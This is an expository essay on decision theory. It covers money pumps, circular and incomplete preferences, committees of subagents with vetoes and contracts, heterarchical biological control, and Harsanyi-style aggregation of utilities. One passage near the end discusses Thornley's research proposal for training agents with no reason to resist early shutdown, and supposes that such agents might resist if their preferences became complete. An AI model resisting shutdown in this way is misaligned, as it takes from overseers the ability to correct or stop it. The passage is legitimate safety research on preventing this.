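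A single person can do something similar by making a plan and sticking to it, as Ainslie's ex-smoker does with a personal rule. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that such a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. It also questions whether being exploitable proves someone irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the resolute defence and assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. If so, Subagent 3 has no reason to keep its commitment when the last offer comes, unless it can bind itself in advance.

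The argument applies to circular priority and to majority cycles, because both give the agent circular preferences while the trades take place. It does not apply in the same way to priorities that depend on circumstances. An animal might give up warmth for food when it is hungry and food for warmth when it is cold. It may lose a little on each exchange, but it gets what it needs at the time. Foresight might help it trade less often, but even without foresight its preferences at any given moment are not circular. See and Move depend on each other, but an exploiter cannot take advantage of this, because it does not make the agent prefer one outcome to another.

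### When the alternatives matter

Some choices look circular only because the description of the options leaves something out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example in which three runners compete in pairs. Runner A has a 55 per cent chance of beating B, B has a 60 per cent chance of beating C, and C has a 65 per cent chance of beating A, so a gambler should bet on A against B, B against C, and C against A.

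No one can use these bets to pump money from the gambler. If A is running against B, the gambler will not pay to switch a bet from A to C, because C is not in the race. The gambler might pay for a race between C and A instead, since a bet on C would be more likely to win, but would then have the best bet available and no reason to pay again. The gambler's preference for a better chance of winning is not circular, even though the runners' chances of beating one another are.

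*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a similar example about holidays. Someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but chooses mountaineering over staying at home. If staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, then "staying at home" describes two different outcomes. The person can then have an ordinary ranking, which from best to worst is staying at home without being a coward, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

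It is hard to decide when a difference in circumstances makes an outcome different. The academic might say that "paying for A when I could have had it free" is worse than just having A and slightly less money, and so refuse to pay. But if every difference counted, any series of choices could be made to look consistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore treats outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It argues that it is rational to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that another option was available. If the traveller also prefers mountaineering to staying at home without being a coward, the preferences are circular and the money pump works.

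This defence can therefore excuse some circular choices, but not those of McCulloch's animal, unless pairing the goals changes the value of each one. A more practical defence is that avoiding cycles can take more effort than it is worth. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare simple rules of choice to rounding in arithmetic, which is reasonable if the effort saved outweighs the occasional error. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that rational preferences must not lead to trouble in any possible situation, and it does not claim that money pumps are likely. That standard is stricter than the one an animal has to meet to survive. McCulloch's ring may be perfectly regular as a mechanism, but that regularity would also let an exploiter predict the animal's next trade.

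### Heterarchical control in living things

Heterarchies may be common in nature even if circular preferences are rare. *Grounding cognition* (Bechtel and Bich, 2021) distinguishes the mechanisms that do an organism's basic work, such as making proteins or moving the body, from the mechanisms that control them. Several control mechanisms often act on the same basic mechanism with no higher controller directing them all, unlike in a company or an army, where several junior managers usually report to one senior manager.

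Bechtel and Bich argue that evolution makes this arrangement likely. A new control mechanism is less likely to do harm if it solves a local problem and leaves the rest of a working organism alone. Evolution adds many such mechanisms, and nothing ensures that they form a pyramid. This argument is compatible with Simon's parable of the watchmakers, which explains why complex things contain stable parts within parts. Bechtel and Bich accept Simon's explanation for the mechanisms that do the basic work, but not for those that control it.

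The internal clock of the bacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* is one such control mechanism. The bacterium lives by photosynthesis, so it needs different genes active at different times of day. The clock consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. KaiA helps KaiC acquire phosphate groups at two sites, first one and then the other. KaiB then attaches to KaiC and inhibits KaiA, and KaiC loses the phosphates in the same order. The two sites pass through four combinations in about 24 hours, and each combination corresponds to a different time of day. Researchers have reproduced the cycle outside the cell with only the three proteins and ATP, the molecule that supplies energy.

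The clock affects genes through two other proteins. One attaches to KaiC and passes a phosphate to the other, which activates about 170 genes and suppresses some others. Later in the cycle, KaiB dislodges the first protein and the pattern reverses. When photosynthesis stops at nightfall, chemical changes in the cell adjust the clock, so it stays in time with the sun. In constant light, the bacteria and their descendants kept up the daily pattern for two weeks, the longest researchers measured.

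Other control mechanisms also adjust the genes that the clock controls, in response to nutrients and toxins. In bacteria, for example, a repressor protein can block a gene until a particular molecule attaches to the repressor. A gene's activity can therefore depend on both the time of day and the chemicals present, without any mechanism that ranks one above the other. Bechtel and Bich observe that the controlled mechanism often has to combine conflicting signals into one response at a low level like this.

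This is good evidence of heterarchical control, but weaker evidence of a heterarchy of goals. Bechtel and Bich describe control mechanisms as making decisions, including a single enzyme that changes shape when a molecule attaches to it. By Bennett's condition, such an enzyme has no wants, because one mechanism explains everything it does. The examples also involve control that depends on circumstances, and none of them shows a cycle in which A overrides B, B overrides C and C overrides A. Nor do they settle whether choice in the brain is distributed in the same way.

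Mammals have a clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain region that receives information about light from the eyes. This clock once looked like the top of a hierarchy. Bechtel (2024), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?*, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced this region in hamsters with the same region from mutant hamsters that had unusually short daily cycles. The recipients adopted the donors' shorter cycles, which suggested that one clock set the time for the whole body.

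Researchers later found clocks in the liver, the kidneys and most other tissues. These clocks respond to their own timing cues, coordinate with one another, and in some cases alter the behaviour of the brain's clock. Bechtel suggests that biologists still speak of a hierarchy partly because it is hard to see how a body could keep time with no clock in charge. He replies that animals organised this way have survived, which shows that the arrangement works but not how. He explains it as a network in which each clock follows its own cues and adjusts to the others.

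## Can a committee of subagents have preferences that no single utility function captures?

Subagents who vote by majority can end up with circular preferences. Requiring unanimity prevents this but leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses a committee that requires unanimity as a general model of agents with incomplete preferences. The committee holds one option at a time. It accepts an exchange if at least one subagent gains and none loses, and otherwise keeps what it has.

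### A committee that orders pizza

Wentworth's example is a committee with two members, one keener on pepperoni and the other on mushrooms. These utilities reproduce its choices:

| | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 3 | 3 |

The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for any of the others. If it has mushroom, Subagent 2 vetoes a trade for pepperoni, which would lower that subagent's utility from 2 to 1. If it has pepperoni, Subagent 1 vetoes a trade for mushroom for the same reason. The committee therefore keeps whichever of the two it gets first, until someone offers a pizza with both toppings.

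No one can run a money pump on this committee. Every exchange it accepts raises the sum of the two utilities, so no series of exchanges can bring it back to where it started.

A single utility function can fit the committee's choices among the four pizzas in the table if it gives mushroom and pepperoni the same number and we assume that the committee never exchanges equals. No utility function fits all of the committee's choices once we add a pepperoni pizza with a slightly better crust, worth 2.1 to Subagent 1 and 1.1 to Subagent 2. The committee would exchange ordinary pepperoni for the better one, so the better one needs a higher number than ordinary pepperoni, and therefore than mushroom. That would mean the committee exchanges mushroom for the better pepperoni, but Subagent 2 still vetoes that exchange.

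One can still number the options so that the committee never moves to a lower number. For example, cheese could get 0, mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and both toppings 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function, because it predicts a choice only where the agent has a preference. Swapping the numbers for mushroom and pepperoni would work equally well. Wentworth objects that either numbering suggests a hidden preference between the two, when the committee prefers to keep whichever one it already has.

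### How many subagents are needed?

The two possible numberings are the utilities of Subagents 1 and 2. Wentworth argues that the same method works for any preferences without cycles. Each subagent has one complete ranking of the options, and the committee prefers B to A only when every subagent ranks B above A. The smallest number of subagents that reproduces the preferences is called their order dimension, which is 2 in the pizza example. The order dimension is finite if the number of options is finite, but an infinite set of options may need infinitely many subagents.

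A third topping raises the number of subagents needed. Suppose an agent can have any combination of pepperoni, mushrooms and olives, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. The agent therefore has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushrooms with olives, so some subagent must veto trading the first for the second. Likewise, some subagent must rank mushrooms alone above pepperoni with olives, and some subagent must rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushrooms.

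Two subagents can't supply all three vetoes, because one of them would have to supply two. If it supplied the first two, for example, it would rank pepperoni above mushrooms with olives, mushrooms with olives at least as high as mushrooms alone, mushrooms alone above pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni with olives at least as high as pepperoni alone. It would then rank pepperoni above itself, which is impossible. Three subagents are enough if each cares most about a different topping and uses the others only to break ties.

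The order dimension is a property of the agent's preferences, not a count of its internal parts. A single mechanism that compared lists of toppings would make the same choices as the committee of three.

### Preferences that depend on the past

Wentworth interprets a missing preference as a tendency to stay put because this also covers agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present state. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are inconsistent if we describe states only by city. Splitting New York into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", removes the inconsistency. The traveller cannot move directly between the two, and so never has to rank them. A committee can then represent the traveller's preferences.

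Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. A market's behaviour depends on how its traders' past gains and losses have divided their wealth, so it may not maximise any single utility function, even though it seems hard to exploit. Suppose one trader always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in shares, another always keeps one-quarter of his, and together they have $100. If she has $80, they want to hold $60 + $5 = $65 in shares. If she has $20, they want $15 + $20 = $35. A single investor with a utility function would normally want the same portfolio in both cases, because the prices and total wealth are the same.

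Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility maximiser whose choices match those of the whole market. Wentworth instead treats the market as a committee of traders. The traders will not voluntarily redistribute their wealth, because someone would lose, so the market has no preference between two divisions of the same total.

Traders can also compensate one another. Suppose an outsider offers a deal that would earn the first trader $10 and cost the second $4. The second would veto it, but if the first pays him $5, both gain. Wentworth therefore allows a committee to accept an offer if some way of carrying it out leaves no subagent worse off.

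Wentworth suggests that human behaviour is also close to that of a committee of utility maximisers. If we could read a person's preferences from a complete map of the brain's connections, he would bet on finding several negotiating optimisers rather than one. His construction does little to support this, because some committee fits any preferences without cycles, whatever produced them. A reader of *Why Subagents?* doubted that human decisions need unanimity, since a majority of subagents might settle them. Another replied that only some subagents are strong enough to block a given decision, and that those few may look like a committee that has to agree.

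### Committees that face risk

*Why Subagents?* deals only with outcomes that are known with certainty. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of utility maximisers could also represent a system that faces uncertainty, and called this a wide-open problem. Economists had already solved part of it. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) studied preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities.

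Their theorem keeps the usual assumptions of expected-utility theory except completeness. Preferences must be transitive, and they must meet two further conditions:

- **Independence:** if an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, it also prefers a gamble between p and any third lottery r to the same gamble between q and r.
- **Continuity:** if an agent prefers each lottery in one sequence to the matching lottery in another, it also prefers the lottery that the first sequence approaches to the one that the second approaches.

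"Prefers" here includes being indifferent. The set of outcomes must also be compact, a condition that holds for any finite list of outcomes and for any range of prices that includes its endpoints. Given these assumptions, there is a set U of utility functions such that

the agent prefers p to q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. In other words, the agent behaves like a committee of expected-utility maximisers who must all agree. This is called a multi-utility representation. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser is the special case where one utility function is enough. Continuity rules out some agents altogether, such as the animal that ranks any gain in safety, however small, above any amount of food.

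With risk, the committee's choices depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the pizza committee has mushroom, and someone offers a gamble that gives both toppings with probability q and plain cheese otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 3q for each subagent. Subagent 2 accepts only if 3q is at least 2, so the committee takes the gamble if q is at least two-thirds. If the committee already has the gamble, it exchanges it for mushroom only if q is at most one-third. For q between these limits, the committee keeps whichever it has. Changing the utilities without changing their order would move the limits.

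The theorem does not determine the number of subagents, so an observer who knew all of the committee's preferences still could not tell how many members it had. Suppose we add a third subagent whose utilities are the average of the first two, and which therefore values mushroom and pepperoni at 1.5 each. It will never veto an exchange that both of the others accept, so the committee behaves as before. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences only if, roughly, each set can be obtained from the other by rescaling utilities, adding constants, combining them with positive weights and taking limits of such combinations.

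They also prove that there is always a single utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent strictly prefers. This function is the counterpart, for gambles, of Wentworth's weak utility function. For the pizza committee, the sum of the two utilities works, but it gives mushroom and pepperoni 3 each, so it loses the information that the committee will not exchange mushroom for a slightly better pepperoni.

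Other voting rules have a similar representation. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) start with independence alone and replace the single committee with a collection of coalitions. The agent prefers one lottery to another if every member of at least one coalition prefers it. Majority voting among three subagents is an example, because any two of them form a coalition that can decide. Using coalitions in this way allows the theory to include circular preferences. Hara, Ok and Riella then add continuity, completeness and transitivity one at a time and show how each narrows the representation.

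None of this settles Wentworth's whole conjecture. The 2004 theorem assumes that everyone knows the probabilities and that preferences do not depend on the past. It also starts from independence and continuity, whereas Wentworth wanted to start from the fact that no one can exploit the system. Finally, the theorem describes which lotteries an agent ranks but not what the agent does when it has no ranking, a gap that mattered more in the later debate. Wentworth's committee has a rule for that case, which is to keep what it has.

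### David and John make a contract

In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with vetoes misses gains that its members want, and that the members can get these gains by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Their example is another pizza committee, made up of David and John.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
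|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. The committee therefore ranks pepperoni above mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. The committee in the 2019 example didn't have it until we added the pepperoni pizza with the better crust.

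Suppose David and John start with either mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and then receive one offer, either anchovy or pepperoni, also with equal probability. Under the contract, John stops vetoing trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Each row of the table has a probability of one in four.

| First pizza | Offer | Result with vetoes | Result with the contract |
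|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

With vetoes, David's expected utility is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25, and John's is (2 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The contract raises David's to 2.5 and John's to 2. They get anchovy half the time either way, but the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer. The committee now ranks the pizzas in a single order, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, so a utility function can represent its preferences.

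The same contract can fail if one offer is more common than the other. Suppose the offer is pepperoni three times in four. With vetoes, David's expected utility is 2.375 and John's is 1.875. If both gave up their vetoes, John's would rise to 2.5, but David's would fall to 2.25, so David would refuse to sign. His would fall because he would trade anchovy for pepperoni three times as often as John would trade mushroom for anchovy.

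Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his only if a random draw, made when they sign, goes against him. John's concession raises the chance of anchovy by one eighth and David's would lower it by three eighths, so a one third chance of David losing his veto keeps the chance of anchovy at one half. All of the chance of mushroom moves to pepperoni. David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

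A utility function can represent the committee after the draw, whichever way it goes. If David loses his veto, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee never trades between pepperoni and anchovy but ranks both above mushroom, so a utility function can assign those two the same utility.

The general argument follows the same steps. If the committee prefers B to A but ranks neither against C, its members can give up vetoes so that the committee sometimes trades A for C and sometimes trades C for B. They choose the probabilities so that C is as likely as before, which shifts some probability from A to B. A committee with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore always do better by some contract, provided the relevant offers have some chance of arising.

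Preferences are strongly incomplete when one option is unranked against two others that are ranked against each other. A committee without such preferences has a utility function. If A is unranked against C, and C against B, then A must also be unranked against B. The options therefore fall into groups whose members are unranked against one another, and the committee ranks any two groups as wholes. It behaves like a utility maximiser that gives every option in a group the same number and does not trade between options with equal numbers. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents who can make contracts tend to become a single utility maximiser. Which utility function it maximises depends on how the subagents bargain, and Harsanyi's theorem bears on whether it must be a weighted sum of theirs.

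This also reverses Wentworth's account of markets. If a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing contracts that would benefit all of them, and a third party could take a share of the gains for arranging one. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask why economists who deny that markets have a representative agent have not become rich this way. The challenge is weaker if arranging a contract costs more than the traders would gain from it.

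Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The argument assumes that David and John agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no randomised contract that appeals to both, although bets or insurance might help. The argument also assumes that each pizza has a fixed value, but if many vegetarians were offering sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza would be worth having to trade. Its value would then fall as the time left to trade ran out, so the contract would have to specify a policy for changing circumstances.

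They also acknowledge that David and John behave inconsistently, since each considers the future when signing the contract but ignores it when deciding whether to veto an exchange. This behaviour makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent in advance. It is less clear why an agent that could look ahead would use the veto rule.

### Planning ahead without ranking everything

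The philosopher Elliott Thornley focused on this last point in his reply. He argued that the loss comes from vetoing one exchange at a time, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can instead compare whole sequences of exchanges. The agent should reject any sequence if another available one is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It can then choose freely among the rest.

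Suppose David and John apply this rule to the example with equal offers, before they know which pizza they will start with. They always accept pepperoni in exchange for mushroom, so they have four plans.

| Mushroom, offered anchovy | Anchovy, offered pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep mushroom | Keep anchovy | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Take anchovy | Take pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Take anchovy | Keep anchovy | 2.75 | 1.5 |
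| Keep mushroom | Take pepperoni | 2 | 2.25 |

The first plan is the result of the vetoes, and the second is the contract. Thornley's rule excludes the first because the second is better for both subagents. It permits any of the other three, since moving between them always helps one subagent and hurts the other. The committee avoids the loss as long as it keeps to the plan it picks, but it still has no complete ranking of the plans. Even if the third plan were improved by 0.1 for each subagent, the committee would still not rank it against the fourth.

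An agent with incomplete preferences can keep to the plan more easily than the academic with circular preferences. To escape the second money pump, the academic had to refuse a contract they preferred at the time. The plan never requires the agent to choose something it likes less, because the plan settles only choices where the agent has no preference.

Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which exchanges they will be offered, and that small diagrams of possible choices hide this. Thornley answered that knowing the probabilities is enough, as in the example. He also argued that an agent that foresees a gain can plan to get it without completing its preferences, while one that doesn't foresee it won't know it has missed anything and so has no reason to change.

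*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley with proofs about a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences and picks one that it did not earlier rank strictly below another of those plans. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs cover decision problems with any finite number of choices, so Thornley's point does not depend on the size of the example.

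### Do the gaps disappear anyway?

An observer who saw the agent follow any one of the three permitted plans would see no sign that its preferences were incomplete. The second plan fits an agent that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. The third fits one that ranks anchovy first, and the fourth fits one that ranks it last. Only the plan that the rule excludes fits no ranking.

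Petersen considers the worry that repeated choices will force an agent to behave as if its preferences were complete, and calls this effect trammelling. It can happen when the agent meets choices it never imagined. Suppose an agent is offered pepperoni or anchovy and takes anchovy. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap the anchovy for mushroom. The agent has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Taking the mushroom would leave it with something worse than the pepperoni it turned down, so the rule makes it keep the anchovy.

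Petersen proves that this effect has limits. It cannot occur if an unexpected choice involves only options the agent already knew about. With new options, the limit depends on how many groups the options form, where the agent can rank options within a group but not across groups. For example, an agent might rank all flats by rent and all jobs by salary, but no flat against any job. However many unexpected choices it faces, it can always still choose freely between at least one flat and one job. These proofs assume that preferences are transitive and that chance plays no part after the first choice.

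In a discussion of the proofs, Wentworth objected that Petersen counts the options the agent could have chosen before it started, when what matters is how the agent behaves afterwards. Wentworth argued that if the agent follows one plan from then on, it has in effect completed its preferences at the outset. Petersen answered that choosing an option does not show a preference for it. The agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again, so an observer who inferred a ranking from the first choice could make false predictions.

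The objection is stronger for a single long plan than for repeated choices. Someone who watches an agent carry out one plan can predict the rest of it from a utility function, as Petersen accepts. But that function would not show how much the agent would have paid to change the plan before adopting it, and an agent with incomplete preferences might have paid nothing.

### Contracts between real subagents

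Thornley's rule suits a single agent with incomplete preferences. If the agent consists of subagents with vetoes, each subagent also has to accept the plan. John agrees to take anchovy in some cases to get pepperoni in others, but when he has mushroom and is offered anchovy, he would do better to break the agreement. The randomised contract has the same problem. If the draw lets David keep his veto, John's expected utility is 1.75, compared with 1.875 without a contract. If David loses his veto, his expected utility falls from 2.375 to 2.25. Whoever loses the draw has a reason to withdraw, so the contract needs enforcement.

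Petersen makes a related distinction between a group of subagents and a single agent with incomplete preferences. In the group, Petersen expects the main difficulty to be that subagents trade with one another until the group's preferences are complete. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion for composite agents whose subagents can make binding commitments, but it does not show that an agent without such subagents would also complete its preferences.

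Even subagents that can make binding contracts may fail to agree on one. Working out a contract takes time and effort, which may outweigh the gains from it. Private information can also prevent agreement. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure can in general ensure that they trade whenever both could gain, without an outside subsidy.

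David and John can partly avoid this difficulty because the balanced contract depends on how often each offer arises and how each of them ranks the pizzas, but not on how strongly they feel. They may still disagree over the terms. In the example with unequal offers, both gain from any contract that makes David give up his veto with a probability between one in six and two in three. David wants a low probability and John a high one, so each has a reason to hold out, and David might exaggerate his dislike of pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this when they say that only a breakdown in bargaining would leave the committee with preferences it could improve on.

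The two sides' results are therefore compatible. Wentworth and Lorell give a good argument, though not a full proof, that short-sighted subagents with vetoes can all gain from a binding contract that gives the committee a utility function. Thornley and Petersen show that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences, as long as it plans ahead. Neither result shows what evolution or training will produce. A process that rewards performance might favour complete preferences or better planning.

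The answer matters for AI safety. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down early. The proposal would fail if these agents came to rank courses of different lengths. Petersen's limits on trammelling are encouraging for the proposal, but Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both Dynamic Strong Maximality and Thornley's other conditions.

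## If subagents merge, must the whole maximise a weighted sum of their utilities?

The contract between David and John gives their committee a single utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, such a function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. People debate these conditions, especially whether merging subagents would want the composite agent to meet them.

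### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each subagent is an expected-utility maximiser.
2. The composite agent is also an expected-utility maximiser.
3. If every subagent considers gamble p at least as good as gamble q, so does the composite agent. If at least one of them also strictly prefers p, so does the composite agent.

Economists call the third premise the Pareto condition. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It follows that the composite agent's choices maximise

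U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is the utility of subagent i and each weight wᵢ is a positive number.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof. We can adapt it to an animal with one subagent that wants a meal and another that wants a warm night. Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Meal and warmth | Neither |
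| Toss 2 | Meal only | Warmth only |

Each subagent has an even chance of getting what it wants from either toss. Both subagents are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto condition so is the animal. Because the animal maximises expected utility, the two outcomes in each row must have the same total utility. If we set the utility of "neither" to 0, then

U(meal and warmth) = U(meal only) + U(warmth only).

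The same reasoning applies to smaller gains. Suppose the first subagent is indifferent between a snack and a 60 per cent chance of a full meal. Neither option affects the second subagent, so the animal must also be indifferent. The snack therefore adds 60 per cent as much to the animal's utility as the meal would. In general, the animal's utility rises in proportion to each subagent's utility, and each subagent's weight is the utility the animal assigns to satisfying that subagent alone.

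The theorem also implies that the animal can't prefer Toss 1 on the grounds that this toss always treats the subagents equally, because neither subagent cares about equal treatment.

Harsanyi's subject was how a society should weigh its members' interests, but his reasoning also applies within one mind. *A fungibility theorem* uses a similar result to argue that a person with several values should maximise the expectation of a weighted sum of them. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a composite agent violates the Pareto condition by a small amount, its utility function still differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

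The theorem does not determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose rescaling each utility function so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adding the rescaled functions. Under this rule, the foraging animal from the earlier example still stays in its burrow, which scores 2, while the burrow mouth scores 1.51 and open ground scores 1.

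The result can depend on which options we include when we rescale. Suppose one subagent prefers x to y and another prefers y to x. If these are the only options, they tie with a total of 1 each. Now add an option z that the first subagent ranks between x and y and the second finds far worse than either. Rescaling the second subagent's utilities to include z might shrink its difference between x and y from 1 to 0.1. Option x then wins by 1.9 to 1, even though z is neither subagent's first choice. Peitler and Schlag avoid this in one version of their rule by rescaling over every possible option, available or not.

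### Leaving no gain unclaimed

Harsanyi assumes that the composite agent maximises expected utility, but another argument for weighted sums does not. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another, and the Pareto frontier is the set of results that such plans achieve. If two parties merge on terms that fall short of the frontier, they could both have done better, so they have a reason to keep negotiating until they reach it.

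Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that every plan on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. We can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. If the merged agent can toss a coin to choose between any two plans, it can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the available points form a shape with no dents. At any point on the frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of this line gives the weights.

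In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the weighted sum is 20 for splitting the cake, 30r for giving it all to Alice and 30(1 − r) for giving it all to Bob. The robot therefore splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds.

If half a cake were worth only 15, the frontier through the three divisions would be a straight line. With equal weights, every division would score 15, so the robot would have no reason to choose one over another. Alice and Bob could still toss a coin to decide whose utility function the robot should maximise.

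The strongest case for weighted sums is that the subagents all gain from reaching the Pareto frontier, though they may bargain over where on it to end up. Where the frontier curves, they can build a particular utility maximiser, and where it is flat, they can toss a coin to choose one.

### Alice and Bob after the merger

In March 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the flat frontier to argue against weighted sums. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility gets more weight, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

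One reader replied that the example underestimates how much risk such people would accept. Someone who values cake in exact proportion to the amount should gladly trade a guaranteed amount for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much and a 50% chance of none.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob have $60. A cake costs $2 to supply to one of them and $3 to the other, but they don't yet know which. If they split the money, each gets 15 or 10 cakes, an average of 12.5. An agent that weights their utilities equally spends everything on whoever is cheaper to supply, so each gets 30 cakes or none, an average of 15. Before they know who is cheaper to supply, both therefore expect more cake under this agent, which Ngo calls indifferent. If extra cake became less valuable the more they had, as in Critch's example, an agent maximising a weighted sum could also divide the cake between them.

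Ngo accepted these points but replied that the arrangement breaks down when bargaining is less than ideal. Whoever is more expensive to supply gets nothing and has a reason to defect. An ally of Alice could also divert Bob's share of the money to her by offering the merged agent cheap cakes on condition that Alice eats them. Finally, each party has a reason to lie. Ngo expects them to exaggerate how hard they are to supply, presumably to negotiate a higher weight. Once the weights are fixed, they would want to seem cheap to supply instead.

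Subagents can also exaggerate their values, as the foraging animal's food subagent could when the animal summed its subagents' reports. Rescaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 prevents this but not every lie. For example, the food subagent could claim that the burrow mouth is as good as open ground. The burrow mouth would then score 2.34, beating the burrow's 2, and the food subagent would get 5 instead of 4.

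More generally, Ngo objects that the merged agent has no mechanism for protecting Alice's interests and Bob's separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but no weighted sum of their utilities includes that. This makes merging risky when they can't foresee every decision the merged agent will face.

### Preferring a coin toss

Suppose the cake can't be cut. A composite agent that values fairness might prefer tossing a coin to giving the cake to either person outright, but the independence axiom rules this out. If the agent is indifferent between Alice and Bob getting the cake, the axiom implies that replacing "Alice gets it" with "Bob gets it" on one side of the coin doesn't make the toss better or worse. Bob then gets the cake either way, so the original toss must be exactly as good as giving it to him.

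Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, rejects the independence axiom for this reason. His alternative, geometric rationality, replaces the weighted sum with a geometric average of the subagents' expected utilities. If the subagents have equal weight, maximising this average is equivalent to maximising the product of their expected utilities. If the cake is worth 1 to each person and Alice gets it with probability p, the product is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, and it is 0 if either person is certain to get the cake.

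Garrabrant gives an example in which Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. These utilities fit his description:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 20 |

If Alice and Bob can only choose between Atlanta and Boston, the products of their utilities are 10 and 16, so they choose Boston. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will move there. If they plan to move to Atlanta otherwise, Alice's expected utility is 4.2 and Bob's is 16.4, so the product is 68.9. If they plan to move to Boston, their expected utilities are 4 and 16.8, so the product is 67.2. They therefore choose Atlanta, which Alice prefers, as their fallback, because Bob already gains so much from the chance of California.

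The couple's choices violate independence, because adding the same chance of California to both plans changes which city they prefer. No fixed weights would produce both choices, except by breaking ties. Atlanta has a higher weighted sum than Boston only if Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, with or without the chance of California.

The couple can still reach the Pareto frontier each time. The frontier argument shows that any one Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum, but not that the same weights apply to the next decision. Harsanyi's theorem gives fixed weights, but only because it assumes the composite agent satisfies independence.

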